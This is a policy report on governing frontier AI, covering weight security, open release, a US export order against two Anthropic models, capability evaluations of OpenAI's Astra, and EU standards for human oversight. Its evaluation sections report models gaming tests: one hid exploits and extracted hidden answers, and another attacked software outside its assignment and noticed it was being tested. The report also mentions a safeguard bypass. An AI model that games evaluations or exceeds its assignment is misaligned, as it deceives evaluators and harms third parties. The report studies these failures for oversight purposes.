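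Applying a low limit to a busy service is also difficult. A token is roughly four bytes of text, so 10 gigabytes is about 2.5 billion tokens, and a large provider may send its customers more than that every day. The developer can restrict the machines that store the weights and let answers leave by another route, but it must then ensure that only answers use that route. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, which could also help expose stolen data disguised as answers.

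A network limit does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a drive. Anthropic added physical security to its roadmap in October as it expanded its own data centers. In its August assessment, the company expected theft to become more tempting as it closed off alternatives such as distillation, and harder to prevent as it added computing sites with uneven security.

### Proving that every copy is gone

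Suppose two governments agree to destroy a dangerous model. An inspector can check that a disk holds the right file and watch the developer erase it, but neither step rules out another copy.

Ordinary training creates many copies of a model's weights. Different groups of chips work with the weights at the same time. Long runs often stop, so the developer regularly saves copies, called checkpoints, to restart from after a fault. The developer may also send the finished weights to several data centers to serve customers.

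A tamper-proof log could record every authorized copy, but Barnett warns that someone could still extract the weights through a side channel, such as variations in a chip's power use. This would be easier for the developer than for any outsider because the developer controls the building. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

A developer that deletes every copy of a model's weights may still be unable to prove it, so a rival government may keep its own model just in case. Chips are easier to regulate by agreement because destroying a chip removes its computing capacity, while deleting a file leaves every other copy intact.

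Barnett's fallback is to start monitoring a developer's inference as soon as a catastrophically dangerous model exists, and to watch for any attempt to move the weights. But somebody may have copied the weights by then. To be sure that such a model is not in use, governments have to act before anyone trains it.

### When a developer publishes the weights

Many developers release their models' weights publicly. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, the gap is four to seven months.

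These estimates suggest how long secrecy can keep a new ability from spreading. An open-weight model should match a closed one released in June 2026 sometime between October 2026 and January 2027. An August post on rud.is expressed the opinion that the freely available GLM 5.3 was already as capable as Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, which implies a much shorter gap than either estimate. The gap may differ from one ability to another, and an ability that other developers have not tried to copy could take longer to spread.

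It also depends on a few companies, many of them Chinese, continuing to publish their best models. An opinion column in Business Standard reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had met technology companies to consider export bans and other restrictions on their top models. If Beijing imposed them, the gap could grow.

Supporters of open release argue that it allows more scrutiny. Anyone with the weights can test a model or study how it works without the developer's permission. Will Depue could look for traces of banned chips in Chinese models only because their developers had published the weights. Openness also helps competition, since a small firm can adapt an existing model instead of paying to train its own, and can choose who runs it.

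The argument about power may be the strongest. If a few companies hold all the best models, those companies, and any government that can give them orders, decide who gets to use them. A customer with its own copy keeps the model when a provider withdraws it, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026.

The main argument against open release is that nobody can undo it. A company that hosts a model can ban a user, keep records of suspicious requests, or add a new safeguard overnight. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone switch to it or stop anyone from removing the safeguards by retraining the model. Barnett adds that if a developer shares weights only with a limited group, authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further, but could not verify that nobody had made another copy.

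The benefits and risks of publishing a model grow at different rates. Publishing one that adds little to what attackers can already do brings the benefits with little added risk, but publishing the first model with a dangerous new ability deprives defenders of months they could have used to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing relies on this head start. It gives selected organizations early access to the company's strongest cyber models so that they can fix flaws in important software. A head start is useful only if defenders can finish in time, and a gap of four months is short for replacing software in hospitals or power plants.

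A rule on open release therefore has to take effect before publication. A regulator could require tests or a delay while defenders prepare. But it would have to predict what people could do with the weights years later, when they have better tools and can run more inference. The developer of a hosted model can correct a mistake in that prediction after release.

### An export order against a hosted model

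In June 2026, the US government used export law to restrict a model whose weights had stayed in the country. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and only a small number of trusted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

The Commerce Department's letter of June 12 required Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. Some news reports called this license requirement a ban. The department relied on its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule about items that might reach foreign military-intelligence users. The letter covered sending the model abroad and also "deemed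 exports", which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the United States. The requirement therefore applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

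The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit could reproduce it. On that evidence, the order kept very little from attackers, who could have used other models instead.

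But the evidence comes from the company under restriction, and the government disagreed. S&P Global reported that Under Secretary Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security told members of Congress the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model." A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing center later judged both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

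On June 26 the Commerce Department exempted a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 it withdrew the requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reported. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day but continued to limit Mythos 5 to selected partners.

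In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, among other commitments, according to DW. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often than before. Anthropic could make this change for every user at once because it still held the weights.

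The order worked quickly. Access ended the same day, and the government got changes it wanted within three weeks. But the order was badly targeted, because a rule about foreign nationals also cut off Americans, including people who used the models to defend computer systems. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. With such checks, a similar order might affect fewer people.

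No published threshold triggered the order, so other developers could not tell what would subject them to a similar one. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the controls but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking," CyberScoop reported.

Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, identifies a more basic legal problem. Export law assumes that an item moves from one country to another, but in this case the weights stayed on servers in the United States and only access to the model crossed the border. Lawyers still disagree about whether existing law clearly treats that access as an export.

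The US export category for model weights exempts published weights because nobody can contain them after release, and Reddie notes that the government doesn't currently enforce the category anyway. Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese open-weight developer Moonshot AI, was one of the eight models that reproduced the Fable 5 exploit in Anthropic's tests. The Commerce Department could cut off Fable 5 with a letter to one company, but it had no comparable way to withdraw copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

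## Can dangerous abilities be measured directly?

In the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the government had not agreed on which test result should lead the government to act. A capability threshold would specify that result, and it could also cover the small distilled models that a compute threshold misses.

Turning a test into a decision takes five steps. First, someone describes a threat, such as an attack on a power grid. Testers cannot let a model attack a real grid, so they choose safer tasks that need similar skills. They score the model on those tasks, and someone sets the score above which a result counts as dangerous. A model that scores above it gets a safeguard, such as restricted access.

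### How OpenAI judged Astra

OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of dangerous ability, High and Critical. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical for cybersecurity. Astra was the first model the company had placed at that level, and OpenAI began releasing it two days after the announcement.

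OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes the threats. They include an attack that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a break-in to international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. A malicious user might direct such an attack, or the model might take harmful actions that nobody asked for.

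Most of the tasks concerned exploits, code that takes advantage of a flaw in software. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with the patches that fixed them. The model earns credit for each stage of an attack it completes, up to running arbitrary code. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning setting.

OpenAI suspected that this score was too high, because Astra might have read about the flaws during training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published one and used it to take control. The company built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

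Other tests covered a wider range of software. Irregular, an outside security company, ran the last three in the table.

| Test | What the model must do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench, best of four tries | Work out how programs function without seeing their source code | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that in OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
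| FrontierCyber | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| FrontierCyber, "Elite" challenges only | The same, at the hardest level | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| CyScenarioBench | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

OpenAI's own experts also had Astra attack a real browser and a real operating system, with up to 64 copies of the model helping. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

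No particular score marks the line. Under the framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

Someone has to decide what counts as "many" and "hardened". OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat one browser and one operating system, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Astra may have had more time or computing power in OpenAI's tests, or OpenAI and Irregular may define "hardened" differently. Outsiders cannot determine why the results differ because OpenAI is withholding the product names and configurations while the flaws may still be unpatched. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, but a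 developer in a greater hurry could have rated Astra only High on the same results.

The designation led OpenAI to encrypt Astra's saved weights, monitor every use of the model with tools, and pause internal work that did not meet the new rules. OpenAI also limited the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The ordinary version of Astra completes 2.4% of requests for a working demonstration of an exploit, compared with 92% for approved defenders in the company's Daybreak Blue program. OpenAI warned that the restrictions might interrupt other users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

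The threshold binds OpenAI only as long as the company chooses, because OpenAI wrote it, ran most of the tests and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. An internal advisory group made a recommendation and the company's leadership made the decision, based on a report that the public has seen only in summary.

### One model, several scores

Results for the same model can also vary a lot. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid exploits in its practice submissions to learn about the tests it would face, and in another it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

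| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Outside the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that an estimate of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6. An estimate of 270 hours would mean it could do almost seven weeks of full-time human work. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It used the long-term trend and other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

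The estimates vary so widely partly because the suite has few long tasks. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, so changing the result on one moves the success rate at that length by 20 percentage points. Writing more long tasks is slow and expensive, because someone has to find out how long each one takes a person.

How to score cheating depends on what the test is for. A test of whether a model can do honest software work should count cheating as failure. But a model that breaks into its own test environment has shown a skill that matters in a cyberattack. Cyber benchmarks also have different rules for attacks that use a flaw other than the intended one. Such an attack earns no credit on ExploitGym, another of the tests OpenAI used, while Astra's detour through a different V8 flaw could earn full marks on ExploitBench.

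The software around a model, often called a harness, also affects the result because it controls which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work the model can see. The ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, and reported scores of 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's memory. The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, but the higher figure is more relevant to a safety threshold because an attacker would use whatever software worked best.

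Some tests contain mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. If every error had made the official answer wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the uncorrected version and could not have crossed a legal threshold of 60%. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser engines, was unreliable at checking whether a model had found the right flaw. OpenAI built a better grader and reported the problem.

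Safety training can hide an ability without removing it. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Experts' consensus answers score 80%, which OpenAI uses as a rough threshold. Astra scored 63% because it declined to answer many questions fully. Counting every such refusal as a correct answer raises the score to 90%, the figure OpenAI used. A user who found a way around the refusals would probably get a score between the two, which could be above or below the threshold.

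### What a failed test can show

A working exploit proves that a model can produce one. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have stopped too early, given it poor tools or asked in the wrong way. Astra took 29 hours to break into the browser, so a team that allowed one day would have recorded a failure.

Testers can also miss a dangerous ability by chance. If a model has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt at an attack, a tester who makes 20 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes, while an attacker who makes 500 has a 99% chance of at least one. Even Astra's failure on all seven of Irregular's hardest challenges is weak evidence that it can't solve them. If its chance of success was the same on each, seven failures are consistent with a chance as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Attempts are also getting cheaper. Irregular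 estimated that each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI accepts the general point and calls its results "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because more training, longer runs or better software could reveal more. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart had made the same argument in *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024). They argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities, and can assess some misuse risks if the testers work hard enough, but cannot establish an upper bound, reliably predict what future models will do, or robustly assess risks from autonomous systems. They consider these limits fundamental to current methods and conclude that tests should not be the main way to ensure safety.

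Misuse is an important exception. If a tester with more skill, time and computing power than a criminal gang can't get a model to do something dangerous, the gang probably can't either. This argument is much weaker for a government's hackers, or for people who get the model's weights and can spend years improving the software around it.

The danger from an autonomous system depends on what it will do as well as what it can do, and small changes to a test can alter its behavior. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated network where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects that were not part of the assignment in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it attacked such projects in 2 of 500. A company cannot use either rate to predict what Astra will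 do when the company's instructions are ambiguous in some other way. Models can also recognize tests. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting.

### When the score becomes the goal

A test works best when nobody has a reason to change the result. Once people aim at a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what it was supposed to measure, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. A school that teaches only the questions from last year's mathematics exam will raise its grades without teaching much mathematics.

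This can happen unintentionally with AI models. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text, which may include a test's questions or discussions of them. Developers also compete on public benchmarks, and practicing on similar problems can raise a score more than the general skill. Astra's perfect result on ExploitBench probably combined real ability with memory, and OpenAI needed a new test to separate them. That test will work only until the flaws of June to August 2026 enter another model's training data.

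Safety thresholds give a company that wants to avoid expensive safeguards an incentive to get a low score. It can lower the score by giving the model less time, leaving out useful tools or counting refusals as failures. An outsider who sees only the final percentage cannot easily tell whether the low score came from these choices or from a weak model. A law that attached heavy duties to a test result would strengthen the incentive.

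Models also find shortcuts that a test's designers overlooked. In one biology test, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many were correct. Some early versions of OpenAI's Astra model inferred the number from a label in the test software that included the words "single_true". With that information, a model could have scored about 20% by guessing, still below the threshold of 30%. The finished Astra scored zero, so the leak did not lift it above the threshold, but OpenAI cited the problem when it retired the test.

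Tests also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI has retired the two benchmarks it used to decide whether to rate a model High in cybersecurity, because the best models had reached the top of the scale. It may soon retire two of its four High-level biology tests for the same reason. A law that specified a particular benchmark would need updating about as often as one that specified a number of FLOP.

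### A threshold that nobody outside can see

One defense is to keep test questions secret, since developers cannot train on questions they have never seen. The US government took this approach in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which told several agencies to create a classified benchmarking process for AI models' cyber abilities within 60 days. The agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's main electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting other officials.

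Developers can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order also tells officials to help organizations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Participation is voluntary for developers, so a company could learn that its model was covered and still release it without giving the government early access.

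On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished its voluntary AI testing framework. It did not publish the document or the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

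There are good reasons to keep the tasks secret. A realistic test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks may contain a working attack, or a flaw in software that hospitals and banks still use. The NSA may also know of flaws that private testers don't, which would make its tests harder and more realistic. And a company that wanted its model to score low would find it harder to prepare for a test it couldn't see.

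Secrecy also prevents the kinds of checks that found problems in other tests. Outside researchers cannot check a classified benchmark for wrong answers, ask how it treats cheating or see which harness it uses. If the threshold is also secret, a developer cannot predict whether its model will be covered, and nobody outside the government can tell whether rival companies are treated alike. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected to accepting high-stakes AI on "institutional faith" instead of verifiable evidence.

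In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes publishing the threshold while keeping the tests classified. Export controls have worked this way for decades. They state the encryption key length or processor performance at which the rules apply, so companies know their obligations while the government's assessment methods stay secret. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but warns that without published thresholds and deadlines, reviews will depend on companies' relationships with officials.

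The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a company can read a key length off its own design but can't determine a model's hacking ability that way. A published description such as "can exploit unknown flaws in hardened systems" would leave as much room for judgment as OpenAI's framework does. De Mooy's alternative, a public compute threshold that decides which models get a classified test, would be easier to apply. But it would miss dangerous small models unless officials could also select models below the threshold for testing.

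### Allowing for error

Developers can handle an uncertain measurement by acting before a model reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7, more than three weeks before the company designated Astra, that OpenAI could not rule out Critical abilities. The company strengthened Astra's safeguards without waiting for proof. It took a similar approach to biology, where three of its four High-level tests put Astra above their rough thresholds once refusals counted as successes. OpenAI therefore applied the High safeguards, even though laboratory studies might later show they were unnecessary.

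This usefully shifts the burden of proof, because a developer needs a reason to leave a safeguard off. But tests can never completely rule out an ability, so somebody still has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. The margin also has to be wide enough for the next model. On Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 1 of 22 challenges and Astra solved 10. If someone had set a margin of a few challenges based on Sol's score, Astra would have exceeded it little more than two months after METR's report on Sol.

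Using several tests limits the damage from a bad one, because a test with wrong answers and a test that has leaked into the training data are unlikely to mislead in the same way. OpenAI's cyber assessment drew on six automated benchmarks, its experts' work on real targets and Irregular's results, but these sources were not fully independent. Every vulnerability in ExploitBench and its replacement was in V8, as were many of those in SEC-bench Pro and 181 of ExploitGym's 869 challenges. A model that knew V8 unusually well would have looked strong on all four. The most useful additions were therefore the tests on other software, especially those that somebody else had designed.

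Outside testers can also get much deeper access than ordinary customers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a version without the usual safeguards and let it read the model's raw reasoning. With this access, testers can tell whether a model is unable to do something or is refusing to, and can sometimes see why an attempt failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes wider audits of developers that would let outsiders see far more, including how the company trained the model and uses its computing power.

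Current arrangements give testers little time and limited independence. Apollo Research had three days with Astra and could read its reasoning on only two. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior it found were not substantial evidence either way, partly because the model so often detected that it was being tested. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on private information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its findings, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

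Even a careful result can go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding may become misleading "within days or weeks" as the developer changes the model or the software around it, or as people use it in new ways. They recommend stating the conditions under which each finding holds and having it lapse automatically when those conditions change. A new harness would be one such change, judging by Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

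Timing is harder to fix, because developers can test only a model that already exists. They can test saved copies during training, which gives earlier warning, and OpenAI found signs of Astra's abilities before it was ready for release. But by the time a copy performs alarmingly well, the developer already has weights to protect. Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if someone could modify it to become so, and testing the unmodified model may not reveal that. A threshold that takes effect only after a test would come too late to prevent the creation of a model that dangerous.

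## What can a technical standard require of an AI developer?

A test score helps a regulator only if people agree on how to run the test and what to do about the result. In many industries, technical standards provide that agreement. A standard for ladders can specify the load, where to hang it and how far the ladder may bend, so that two laboratories agree on whether a ladder passes. Standards can also cover work done before the finished product is tested, such as how an AI developer protects a model's weights during training. Companies usually follow standards voluntarily, unless a law or contract requires them to.

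### How a European standard gains legal force

The EU AI Act relies on standards for its rules on high-risk systems. These include AI for hiring, policing, border control and critical infrastructure, as well as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act sets broad requirements, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and leaves the details to European standards bodies. A standard gains legal force in five steps:

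1. The European Commission sends a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, the two bodies responsible.
2. Experts from national standards organizations write a draft in a joint committee called JTC 21.
3. The national organizations collect public comments and vote, a stage that lasts 12 weeks, as the blogger adamleonsmith explained in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.
4. The committee revises the draft, and CEN and CENELEC adopt and publish it.
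5. The Commission checks the text against the law and, if the two match, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

After the last step, a company that follows this "harmonized" standard has a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. A company may comply in some other way, but then it has to show that its system meets the requirement. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* specifies that the presumption applies only to requirements that the standard covers.

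The Commission requested the high-risk standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, only EN 18286, on quality management, had completed all five steps. The two bodies adopted it in July 2026, and it took effect on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took three years and five months, beginning two months after OpenAI released GPT-4 and ending six weeks after the company began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

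To speed up the work, the standards bodies asked in October 2025 for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be available by the last quarter of 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). They also cut the number of stages before publication. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, the law firm CMS reported. At least one important standard now looks likely to miss the target. Public comment on the human oversight draft closed only on October 7, 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) from the German standards institute, DIN. That standard is therefore unlikely to gain legal force before 2027.

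The text on EUR-Lex shows that lawmakers cited delays in the standards when they amended the AI Act in 2026. They postponed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and policing by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and set August 2, 2028, for safety components in regulated products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, the duties apply to a system already in service on those dates only if its design later changes significantly. The postponement therefore gives companies more time to deploy systems that may never have to meet the duties.

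Outsiders have had trouble following how the EU's AI standards are written. On November 27, 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Ombudsman says a complainant had earlier questioned the Commission about CEN and CENELEC's transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft standard on human oversight, although the EU's highest court ruled in 2024 that harmonized standards form part of EU law and that the public has an overriding interest in seeing them.

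### Procedures, tests and results

A management standard sets out how a company should organize its work. A testing standard specifies how to measure something, and a performance standard sets the result a product must achieve. The table applies each to stopping an AI agent.

| Kind of standard | Example in AI | What it might require for stopping an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Management | ISO/IEC 42001 | Name the person responsible and review the arrangements every year |
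| Testing | ISO/IEC 24029, on the robustness of neural networks | Send stop commands at random moments in 3,000 runs and record how long the agent takes to halt |
| Performance | None among the major published international standards | The agent halts within two seconds at least 99.9% of the time |

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the best-known management standard for AI. Organizations that adopt it write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks, audit themselves and correct the faults they find. An outside body can certify that they do this. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released its AI Risk Management Framework the same year. This voluntary guidance has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Users decide for themselves how much risk to tolerate.

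Most published AI standards help companies describe or organize their work. *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's official quality portal, Portail Qualité, lists 11 major international standards. Only the one on neural networks is mainly about testing. The others cover subjects such as terminology, data, bias, transparency and management. Standards for testing AI, functional safety and human oversight were still in development in July 2026.

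Europe's first harmonized standard, EN 18286, also covers management, specifically how an organization sets up, runs and maintains a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). It supports Article 17 of the AI Act, on the provider's internal procedures. European experts wrote it partly because existing standards did not match that article. Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the general quality standard ISO 9001 supplies the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires, according to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026). Articles 9 to 15, which set the requirements for the AI system itself, still had no harmonized standard in October.

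A company can meet a management standard even when its AI system doesn't follow commands. Suppose a certified company's coding agent keeps running after an operator tells it to stop. The company records the fault, looks for the cause and plans a correction, and an auditor confirms that the company followed its procedures. The company can keep its certificate even if the agent fails to follow the next command while engineers are still working on the problem.

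Management standards are still worth having. A stop button does little good if nobody has the authority to press it, and a company without records may not notice that the button has failed. Management standards also stay valid longer, because a rule that makes somebody responsible for stopping a system applies whatever the system can do. A performance standard gives more information about the danger but has to be revised as models change, and the European process is far too slow for that.

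### What aircraft certification rests on

Dario Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed regulating frontier AI the way the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Third parties would test models above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organizations that the government authorizes and inspects.

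Aircraft certification depends on failure data. Under FAA guidance, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test a new aircraft for that directly, because a manufacturer would need about three billion flight hours without such a failure to be 95% confident of meeting the target. If 1,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, they would take a thousand years to accumulate those hours.

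Engineers measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how the failures combine. If two independent hydraulic systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Regulators also consider service records. They let some twin-engine airliners fly up to three hours from the nearest suitable airport, partly because the planes' engines shut down in flight no more than about once in 50,000 engine hours.

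Comparable data barely exist for AI. Perez's count of 1,213 incidents of AI harm doesn't include how many hours the systems ran without one. The usual calculation also fails because copies of a model share the same weights. An input that misleads one copy will probably mislead the others, so having a second copy check the first is a weaker safeguard than a second hydraulic system.

One advantage of AI is that operating experience accumulates quickly. A developer running 100,000 copies of an agent collects three million hours of operation in 30 hours. If no copy fails in that time, the developer can be 95% confident that such failures occur less than once in a million hours. But this holds only for the same model doing similar work, and only if somebody would have noticed a failure. Months of routine office work would provide little evidence about what an agent would do with a rare opportunity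 to escape its restrictions. Past failure rates are also a poor guide when an attacker is searching for a weakness.

Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, developers trace code to written requirements and test it, with stricter checks where a fault could cause a crash. Aviation does not rely on failure rates for software, because software does not wear out as mechanical parts do. The most relevant precedent for AI is therefore partly a process standard. But developers don't write a neural network's weights by hand and can't trace an individual weight to a requirement, so following a careful process is weaker evidence of how the product will behave.

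The FAA model could still give someone outside the company the power to refuse a release. Amodei also wants prompt incident reports, which would start to build the missing record. He expects the comparison with aircraft to stop working at some point, and thinks governments may need more aggressive measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

### Turning human oversight into a requirement

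Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret, disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system in a safe state. Providers have to help them guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

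Organizations that use a high-risk system also must follow the provider's instructions, carry out the oversight measures and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, according to the German technical association VDE.

These duties depend on a system's intended purpose. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, that purpose determines whether the system is high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines, and keeping a person involved does not change the classification. Regulators would assess several agents working together toward a high-risk purpose as one system. A general coding agent would usually fall outside Article 14, regardless of its capability.

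The draft standard on human oversight begins to turn this article into engineering requirements. As set out in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), it distinguishes between reviewing decisions afterward, responding to alerts and monitoring continuously. In about two pages, it covers reaction time, overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, cases in which a human cannot intervene in real time, and ways to disregard, override or reverse outputs and to move a system to a safe state. These clauses mainly concern the overseer's tools, time and judgment, and none is devoted to a system that works against its overseer.

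Reaction time shows why a working stop button is not enough. People can prevent a harm only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to halt < time until the harm occurs

Suppose an agent malfunctions and could delete a company's database 40 seconds later. An alert appears after 5 seconds, a person takes 60 seconds to read it and decide to stop the agent, and the agent takes 2 seconds to halt. The agent would therefore stop 27 seconds too late. A standard would then have to require something else, such as suspending the agent automatically or making it get permission before it deletes anything.

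A requirement that a laboratory could test would need to state at least the following:

- what has to stop, including other copies of the agent and any programs it has started, and what counts as a safe state
- who gives the order, and how many agents that person supervises
- how quickly the system must halt, how reliably, and over how many trials
- the conditions of the test, including tasks that the agent cannot finish if it obeys
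- which changes to the model, its tools or its permissions would make a new test necessary

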